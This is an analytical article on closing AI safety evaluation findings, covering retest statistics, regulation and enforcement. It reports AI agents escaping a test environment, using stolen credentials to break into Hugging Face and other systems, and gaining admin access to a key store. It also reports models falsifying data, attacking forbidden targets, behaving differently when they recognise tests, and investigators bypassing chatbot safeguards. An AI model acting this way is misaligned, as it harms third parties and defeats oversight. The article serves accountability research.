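The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, published the results of covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on November 18, 2026. The AI-written article *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) compares how news outlets covered the tests. GAO's investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a homemade bomb and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards activated on all four, but the investigators got around them and had usable information in less than 12 hours.

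GAO's Kevin Walsh said that the safeguards "failed", while the written report described them as activating before investigators circumvented them. These descriptions are compatible because the safeguards detected the danger but didn't stop it. That is a different fault from failing to detect the danger, and it probably needs a different fix.

GAO also pointed out that the information wasn't new, that it tested each chatbot only once, and that the sample wasn't statistically significant. If each attempt to get around the safeguards had a 50 percent chance of working, all four would still succeed about one time in sixteen. The tests show that someone can get past each company's safeguards, but they give little idea of how often such attempts succeed.

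The public can't easily tell whether the companies have fixed what GAO found. The report doesn't identify which chatbot produced which plan, so outsiders can't match a company's later changes to a particular failure. GAO has good reason to withhold those details, since they could help people get attack plans. Less than three weeks had passed by early December, so a company's silence at that point wouldn't mean much.

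Even if GAO repeated its tests, one try per chatbot wouldn't be enough to show that a company had fixed the problem. If a method of bypassing a safeguard works half the time, it will fail in half of single retests even when the company has fixed nothing. Five failures in a row would be much better evidence of a fix, since without one they would happen only about 3 percent of the time.

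## What would count as fixing a problem found in an AI model?

A blocked fire exit breaks a known rule and has a known fix. Someone clears the exit, and an auditor can check it by walking through the door. But a dangerous capability in an AI model may not break any rule, and the developer may be unable to remove it without losing something useful.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking under its safety framework. The same skill helps defenders find flaws before criminals do, and OpenAI left it in place. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release, trained it to refuse more harmful requests and added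 monitoring. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

An auditor would not close a finding about a locked exit because the factory had posted a guard beside it. For some AI capabilities, however, the only available fix may be a safeguard that leaves the capability in place. Closing the finding then means agreeing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

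### Closing each kind of finding

AI companies and evaluators have no widely agreed criteria for closing a finding. The table shows what closing one could mean if they required an outside check of each repair, as is done for factories.

| Finding | What could close it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | The developer removes it, restricts access, adds strong enough safeguards or doesn't deploy the model | For removal, the best attempts to bring it out fail; otherwise, tests of the restrictions and safeguards |
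| Safeguard failure | Attackers with an agreed level of skill, time and money can't get through | New attacks on the version that customers use |
| Harmful tendency | The behavior becomes rarer than an agreed limit in realistic conditions | Many runs on unfamiliar tests, plus monitoring of real use |
| Weakness in company procedure | The procedure works from day to day | Records, coverage figures and unannounced drills |

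It is especially hard to prove that a capability is gone, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the model's computing budget improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. A model that cannot complete a task when retested on a small computing budget might therefore complete it on a larger one. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators with little time or access are more likely to miss dangerous capabilities.

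If the developer restricts access instead, the evaluator has to test whether an ordinary customer can still get the advanced features and whether a thief could copy the model and run it without its safeguards. Deciding not to release the model resolves the finding only for customers. If the company's own staff keep using the model, the finding should stay open for internal use.

Weaknesses in procedure are the most similar to findings from factory audits. Closing METR's finding about OpenAI's unmonitored agent traffic, for example, would require an agreed figure for monitoring coverage and an outsider who could check it against the company's logs. An evaluator could test whether staff respond to alarms by staging harmless incidents without warning and timing the response.

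### How many clean retests are enough?

Suppose that a repaired model still fails in a share *p* of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes *n* of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. Evaluators usually want 95 percent confidence, so they look for the failure rate that would produce a clean run only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, 60 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 5 percent. Ruling out rates above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 such trials. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) likewise treats safety as an upper bound on the failure rate rather than a count of zero failures.

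In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often a faulty model would get a perfect score. The middle column corresponds to the largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined.

| True failure rate | Clean result in 250 trials | In 2,100 trials | In 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
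| 0.01% | 97.5% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A clean test result is good evidence that a common failure is gone, but not that a rare one is. The acceptable failure rate depends on how harmful the failure is and how many people use the model. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1 percent means a thousand failures a day, which might be tolerable if the failures are bad jokes but not if they are help with a biological weapon.

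Apollo Research's tests of Astra show that a problem can look fixed when a model is tested too few times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulated research task, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. This is a large improvement, but if Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsified data.

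Repeating a test is much easier with AI than with factories. Apollo had three days to test Astra and completed more than 10,000 runs. A brand that audits a factory once a year would need 60 years to collect 60 trials, and the factory would change during that time. A developer can keep a model version unchanged, but outsiders can repeat an old test only if the developer keeps that version available to them.

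### Attackers who learn from each attempt

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Test prompts often aren't independent, because their writers produce many variations on a few templates. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a family are. With families of 25 and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts are worth only about 880 independent ones. A clean result then excludes failure rates above roughly 0.34 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

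Attackers are a much bigger problem for the calculation. Suppose one request in a million gets past a filter. A test of 3,000 random requests will almost certainly include none of these. An attacker who learns from each refusal might find one in an afternoon, then use it every time and share it with others. The same filter would then fail close to 100 percent of the time against these people.

Kaur therefore counts an entire attack campaign as one trial. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 60 failed campaigns to claim that fewer than 5 percent would succeed. Few evaluators could run that many, because one campaign can take weeks.

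One campaign by good attackers can still provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Suppose a team breaks 90 percent of weak safeguards but only 10 percent of strong ones. It is nine times as likely to fail against a strong safeguard as against a weak one, so one failure raises the odds that the safeguard is strong by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks 85 percent of strong safeguards, a failure raises those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

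Kaur suggests testing the attackers' skill on a model known to have the problem. After a repair, the unrepaired version is an obvious choice. If a new team can't break either version, the test provides very little evidence that the repair worked. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, similarly recommends running otherwise identical tests with a safeguard switched on and off.

The time it takes to break a safeguard may be a more useful measure than its failure rate. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies) reports that the time needed to defeat some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months, although testers eventually defeated every system. If closing a finding required an unbreakable safeguard, no such finding would ever close. A more realistic standard would be that a skilled team with an agreed budget cannot break the safeguard in, say, 40 hours. The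 right budget depends on whom the safeguard is meant to stop.

A safeguard finding on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 should have stayed open because nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the fix. According to the news site The Decoder, experts at the AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a bypass that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. The update may well have worked, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

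For its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it would reproduce each reported bypass, fix it and test again. The security company Penligent reports that the institute had found new bypasses in every round of testing before release, and expected to find similar ones after OpenAI fixed those. OpenAI could therefore fix each reported bypass without resolving the broader finding that skilled attackers can get through in hours.

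### Passing the test without fixing the problem

A developer can also train a model on the reported examples until it passes them, much as a supplier might move its fire extinguishers to suit the next auditor. A retest should therefore include cases that the developer didn't use for the repair. When OpenAI tested Astra against known bypasses, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that the company had not used to create training data. OpenAI also built some of its tests of Astra's behavior after training had ended.

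After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model an extremely difficult hacking task and plants an easier but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not design training tasks to target this test, and warns that this result doesn't show Astra would respect limits in other settings.

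A related test by the AI Security Institute showed that the warning was justified. In the simulation, Astra faced a difficult hacking task, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Clearer instructions are an easy and apparently effective fix, but they help only when someone remembers to write them. Anyone who had closed the finding because of OpenAI's own test would have missed the problem.

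Models can also recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 41 to 51 percent of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior, and strengthening it reduced that behavior.

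A simple model shows when this matters most. Let *a* be the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test and behaves well because of it, and *u* its failure rate in the other runs. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − a) × u.

If *a* is 0.5, a measured rate of 0.17 percent means a true rate of 0.34 percent, which is worse but not dramatically so. If the model recognizes nearly every test, the measured rate will be close to zero whatever *u* is, and running the test another 10,000 times won't help. The same is true if it mainly recognizes the situations where it would otherwise misbehave. Reading the model's reasoning gives only a rough idea of *a*, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

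Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether the institute's test was a simulation, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected its attacks. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake, the 12 percent figure would overstate the danger.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI had Astra redo the final step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tool responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests. But it was flagged more often than its predecessor for searching for credentials such as passwords. A model can improve overall while getting worse in one area, as factories did in the Fair Wear Foundation's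 audits.

Evaluators could also look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness is a reason to give outsiders access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. It also proposes that a third party review sensitive training information and publish only its conclusion. The reviewer could check, without revealing the developer's training methods, whether the developer had trained on the reported test.

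### Repairs that the next version loses

Fixes made to one AI model may not carry over to the developer's next model. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared newer and older models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which test whether models break rules to reach a goal. The newer models misbehaved less often in five families and more often in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

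A newer model can also write less secure code than its predecessor. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never made a common mistake involving numbers too large for the space a program reserves for them. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made that mistake more often than any other company's newest model. Both studies show that good behavior can disappear between versions, but neither tracked problems that a developer had deliberately fixed, so they don't show how often fixes are lost.

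The obvious precaution is to rerun the tests for old findings on every new version, which software engineers call regression testing. OpenAI does this for bypasses found in earlier testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that a finding should apply only to the version and setting that evaluators examined. If a bank and a school use the same model with different tools, a repair that works at one may fail at the other.

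Some repairs are separate from the model itself. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) made existing models behave more safely by adding a short learned prefix to every input. For one model, the prefix increased the number of parameters, the values set during training, by only 0.003 percent. A developer could use such a patch to fix a problem before the next major release. But the developer would have to check that the patch still worked on the next model, and anyone running their own copy of the model could leave the patch out.

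Problems in open-weight models are hard to fix after release, because developers publish the parameters and anyone can download and run them. A developer can publish a repaired version but can't recall existing copies, and people who want the dangerous version will keep it. The developer can close the finding for the new release and for any service it runs itself, but the finding stays open for every old copy. Restricting access to a dangerous capability can therefore count as a fix only before the developer publishes the model.

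### Closure with an expiry date

Formally closing a finding may give people false confidence. Customers may read "closed" as "safe", just as a buyer might have trusted the fresh certificate at Ali Enterprises. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that even after statistical certification, the true failure rate may be above the certified limit, and that regulators have to accept this risk.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, describes a worse possibility. An attacker with access to an AI system leaves it alone until it has passed its tests, then starts interfering. If nobody can withdraw the certificate, the expected number of extra harmful events is

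H × (v − p) × c,

where *H* is the number of tasks that the system then carries out without inspection, *v* is the rate of harmful events under attack, *p* is the normal rate and *c* is the chance that an untouched system passes. With 1,000 tasks, an attack rate of 10 percent, a normal rate of 0.1 percent and a 95 percent chance of passing (invented figures), the attacker causes about 94 extra harmful events. A more demanding test won't reduce this number unless it also fails more sound systems.

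It helps to keep monitoring the system and to be able to withdraw its approval. In one of Singh's experiments, monitoring cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, even though the attacker knew how the monitor worked. The system also carried out fewer tasks, which probably accounts for some of the drop.

Closure should therefore have a time limit and a precise scope. For example, whoever closes the finding could record that a certain model version, with web browsing turned off, fails on fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary requests, and that this conclusion expires in six months. Some events should reopen the finding sooner. The AI Security Institute has suggested testing again when a developer significantly updates a model, connects it to new tools or lets customers train it further, and when outside research reveals new ways to draw out its abilities. Kalkar and colleagues also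 want evaluators to keep monitoring incidents and real-world use after release.

An expiry date only partly answers the objection. Renewal could become the kind of ceremony that Meyer and Rowan described, especially if evaluators run the same test every time. Rerunning an automated test costs little, but renewal could be expensive if it required several weeks of expert attacks, so evaluators would have to save those for the findings that could lead to the worst harm.

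If findings were never closed, a company that had made a difficult repair would look no better than one that had ignored the finding, and would have less reason to make the next repair. Evaluators would also find it harder to see which problems still needed work, as the Bangladesh Accord did when nearly every factory was behind schedule.

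## Can any law or agreement now compel an AI company to fix a finding?

The EU AI Act is the only European or American law on frontier models that expressly lets a regulator order a company to reduce a risk that an evaluation has found. The European Commission has had that power since August 2, 2026. American state laws mostly require companies to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, and the federal government relies largely on a voluntary agreement.

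| Law or agreement | What the developer must do | Power to order a repair | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test its most capable models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; disclose risk assessments | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
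| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Kalkar and colleagues mention none | Kalkar and colleagues give no figure |
| California SB 813 | Nothing, because evaluation is voluntary | No | None for skipping an evaluation |
| White House Accord | Hire an auditor, whose reports go to a committee of the company's board | No | None |

Almost none of these laws and agreements require proof that a finding was fixed. The Commission could evaluate a model again after ordering a fix, but it doesn't have to. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an outsider to check a fix, and Kalkar and colleagues mention no such check in Illinois.

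### How the European Commission can order a repair

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable general-purpose models. If the Commission suspects that a developer isn't controlling those risks, it can take four steps:

1. Under Article 92, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts, and can demand access to the model, including its source code.
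2. It can hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers to make changes, the Commission can make the offer binding.
3. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission tell the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale in Europe or have the developer withdraw it.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses access or doesn't do what the Commission asked.

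The most it can fine a developer is

max(0.03 × worldwide annual turnover, €15 million).

A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. For one with a turnover of €200 million, 3 percent would be only €6 million, so the limit is €15 million.

No outside evaluator has comparable power. But a report from METR or Apollo can't lead directly to an order to reduce a risk, because the concern has to come from the Commission's own evaluation. Many findings wouldn't qualify anyway. For example, a model that sometimes cheats on coding tasks is a nuisance to customers but probably not a systemic risk to Europe. The articles also set no deadline for moving from one step to the next, so officials have to decide each time whether to go further, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had to.

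A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to set a limit on acceptable risk in advance and not to proceed with a model that exceeds it. They also promise to bring in outside evaluators in most cases. OpenAI (2025) announced that it intended to sign, while Meta refused. Because developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, they have some room to excuse an awkward result, though the Commission can still disagree.

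### State laws that hold companies to their own plans

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, leaves companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, has complained about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can choose its own plan and change it later (Fortune, 2026). His group had accused OpenAI of failing to meet even that standard when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

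SB 53 can still lead to a repair indirectly. If a company's framework promises extra monitoring for models that are good at hacking, the company has a legal duty to add it once an evaluator finds such a model. But the company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because it punishes them for breaking them. And if the monitoring costs $5 million, paying a single $1 million fine would be cheaper than adding it.

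New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

Illinois goes further on evaluation by requiring developers to have audits. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies, which addresses part of the dependence problem. But the first audits are more than a year away, and the law covers only catastrophic risks.

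SB 813, which California passed in September 2026, lets the state designate independent verification organizations, outside bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. Developers don't have to use them. Connecticut is trying to encourage voluntary checks through a pilot in which companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. That gives companies a reason to fix whatever would make them fail, but also a reason to look for a lenient checker, which is how pollution auditing went wrong in Gujarat.

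### Three federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department would verify every six months that the largest developers are reducing catastrophic risks. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, also includes audits twice a year, but would override some state laws. It would protect evaluators from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. A small evaluator could then more easily publish a finding that a rich developer disliked, but would also have less to fear if it carelessly passed a dangerous model.

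Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues describe the threshold as a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A court would be a useful check on officials who wanted to punish a company for political reasons. But most findings that evaluators report would fall below that threshold, so the bill would do little to get them fixed. Anthropic said it would rewrite another part of the draft, on state laws.

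### What the White House Accord commits companies to

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

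Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, let unions take a company to arbitration for neglecting repairs.

The agreement originally had no deadlines. In early December, the companies accepted some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

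| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the five commitments covers what happens after they find a problem. A company could meet every deadline without fixing anything. Still, the deadlines are specific enough for outsiders to notice if a company misses one. Binding rules also remain possible, since according to the text "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

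The federal government may already have a stronger tool. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a confidential framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to see it and received 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. If officials can use the framework to hold back a model, companies may fix some findings as a result, but the public can't tell which ones or on what terms.

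### The committee that can stop an OpenAI release

OpenAI is also subject to an agreement that applies to no other developer. In October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring plan, and they obtained 20 concessions in return. The most important, according to critics of the plan at Not For Private Gain (2026), is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

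The nonprofit that controls OpenAI also has a safety committee that can halt model releases, as the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett explained in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). To put some distance between the committee and the business, Delaware gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who don't sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

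The safety committee will presumably receive Transluce's full findings. If so, Transluce will be reporting to people who can stop the product, which few social auditors can count on. But the committee isn't required to act, and its members are OpenAI's own directors.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. The agents were running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models in a supposedly isolated environment. They got out, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it. METR's investigation found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

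California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents were escaping and misusing other organizations' resources.

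OpenAI left a finding open if it ignored the signs, but if it missed them, its monitoring failed and it had no finding to act on. Duball cites a New York Times report that supports the first explanation. According to the report, OpenAI staff raised security concerns months earlier and executives pressed for faster testing.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Before the Hugging Face break-in, agents had intruded on RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and on the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In one case, agents obtained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys.

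OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said its steps since July include publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. These may be good repairs, but the state complains that it can't tell how much risk remains, because OpenAI answered its September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

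### Punishing a lie, punishing harm and ordering a repair

California's lawsuit combines three kinds of legal pressure, and they affect repairs differently.

The state accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its testing. A company can avoid such liability by fixing the problem or by no longer denying it. If a developer's website promises constant monitoring and the monitoring has gaps, deleting the promise is much cheaper than closing the gaps. Honest disclosure is still useful because customers and regulators can respond to it, but it doesn't itself close the gaps.

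The state is asking for $2,500 per violation, so the size of such a penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. Counting one for each of the eighty losses of control would bring the total to $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, while counting one for each of a million misled users would bring it to $2.5 billion.

California also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance because of the danger it created, and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from it. Separately, a private class action alleges that the break-in violated California's computer fraud law, and argues that OpenAI can't escape liability because its agents acted on their own. Liability for harm gives a company a reason to repair before anything goes wrong, but a company can't pay more than it has. It will gain financially from a repair only if

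C < h × q × min(D, A),

where C is the cost of the repair, h is the chance of an accident without it, q is the chance that a court makes the company pay, D is the damage and A is everything the company owns. Suppose that h is 0.1 percent, q is 1, D is $2 trillion and A is $200 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the company expects to pay only $200 million. It would lose money on a $500 million repair that was well worth making. These figures are invented, but this is why liability works worst for the catastrophes that people worry about most.

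Finally, the state wants an injunction, a court order to stop the harmful conduct. This is the only part of the lawsuit that could directly force OpenAI to change how it contains and monitors its agents. A judge could set deadlines and appoint someone to check the work, and a company that disobeys a court order faces much more serious consequences than one that ignores METR. But the state has to win first, and lawsuits like this can take years. OpenAI will have replaced the models involved long before then, so an order about its testing procedures would be more useful than one about a particular model.

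The complaint's caption cites only unfair competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. One reason may be that SB 53's loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or injury. The state is therefore responding to the most prominent AI accident so far with laws it wrote for other purposes.

### Does European law cover a test that goes wrong?

The European Commission might act against OpenAI sooner. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reported that the Commission was asking both companies how they test and contain their models, and that some lawyers think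 the law's research exemption covers such tests.

Article 2 of the AI Act gives those lawyers a decent argument. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI was testing experimental versions.

The same paragraph also supports the other side, because it says the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems, although the phrase seems to describe deliberate trials outside a laboratory rather than a test that escapes from one. Article 55 offers a better argument, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If OpenAI was testing a new version of a model it already sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that these duties already applied. The lawyers' case is stronger if the model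 was entirely new.

A broad exemption would affect far more than one investigation. Until a developer decided to sell a model, the Commission could not order fixes for many of the problems that embedded assessors find in it.

### Should regulators be able to order repairs?

Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement to fix deficiencies. Evidence from factories supports this. At Gap, extra help after a failed audit had no measurable effect until the company threatened to withdraw suppliers' orders. AI evaluators place no orders, so they can't make that threat. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a poll in which 86 percent of Americans favored mandatory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed. A law could therefore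 be popular, but the poll doesn't measure whether it would work.

Opponents worry that lawmakers will require the wrong things. Ziosi calls this an evidence dilemma, because acting early could entrench ineffective rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that technological change made an earlier congressional task force's recommendations obsolete. These concerns are a good reason not to write a particular filter or test into law, but a weaker reason to deny regulators any power to order repairs, since regulators can name the problem and let the developer choose the fix.

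OpenAI made a different objection in its 2025 letter, which asked California to avoid rules that duplicated or contradicted those elsewhere. A developer that has to satisfy the EU, California, New York and Illinois might spend money on four sets of paperwork instead of on fixing a finding. States could reduce this cost by accepting one another's audits.

A company that must fix everything it finds also has a reason to look less hard. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control and reported the number to the state, which then used it in a lawsuit. Other developers may conclude they are better off not counting. This incentive seems to be the most serious objection to binding powers, because most testing happens inside companies. Compulsory outside audits, like those Illinois will require, would make it harder for a company to protect itself by not looking, but auditors still depend on staff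 to keep good records. A regulator could also set lighter penalties for problems that a company reports promptly and fixes, and keep the toughest for those it hides.

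## How could evaluation findings be enforced until they are fixed?

Researchers have proposed most of the parts of a system that would keep an AI evaluation finding open until an outsider confirmed the fix. No proposal includes all of these parts, and nobody has tried them together. The proposals mostly agree on how to report, answer and retest a finding. They disagree about whether a company may keep selling a model while a serious finding is open. That question probably matters more than any other detail.

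*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) summarizes a plan by 34 authors for handling flaws that outsiders discover. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors test whether a company's staff understand the work that AI does for them. Its subject is unusual, but of the proposals in this section, it gives the clearest rules for what happens after a failed audit.

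### Nine steps from report to closure

A procedure that combined the proposals could work like this:

1. The evaluator reports the problem on a standard form and rates its severity. Longpre and Appel want the form to identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw, name the policy it violates and state how often it occurs. In *R-BED*, the rating reflects how bad the harm could be without safeguards, so a company can't lower it by pointing to a filter.
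2. The company makes one person responsible for the response. Charnock and colleagues suggest a senior employee in charge of safety.
3. The evaluator sets a deadline, which could depend on severity, as it does for software flaws on federal computers.
4. The company restricts the model until the fix is ready. Under *R-BED*, the restriction has to block the route to harm. Offering a dangerous feature to fewer customers wouldn't count.
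5. The company responds in public. Charnock and colleagues want it to list the recommendations it will adopt, give a plan and its reasons for declining any others, and then report its progress.
6. An outsider retests the fix. Kalkar and colleagues want the evaluator to state in the original report what evidence would show that the company had solved the problem. The retest should also check that the fix hasn't broken something else.
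7. A public record shows the finding's status. Brundage and colleagues propose a website with each company's safety policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions, to which someone could add open findings.
8. If the company misses the deadline, the evaluator takes the finding to the board and, in exceptional cases, to the government, as Charnock and colleagues recommend.
9. The finding reopens when the evidence for closing it goes out of date. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists retraining, changes in deployment and new attack methods among the reasons to check again.

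Serious findings seem rare enough to make this practical, though it would be too much work for every odd chatbot answer. The Belfer Center study includes 179 significant-risk findings from 42 months of published evaluations, which is about four a month across all developers. Internal tests would add more, and evaluators are finding more as they get better access.

### Where the proposals disagree

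Charnock and colleagues rely first on the company's own management and board. They fear that developers will refuse to host evaluators who can go straight to the government, at least while hosting them is voluntary. Kalkar and colleagues would move decisions outside the company. A panel of evaluators who did not take part in the original test would review technical disputes, and an arbitrator would make binding decisions about access.

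Kalkar and colleagues also criticize embedding evaluators in companies, because they think it lets developers set the terms. This is a fair worry, but embedded evaluators can see whether a company is fixing a problem. A visiting evaluator may not learn that the company ignored a finding until the next visit.

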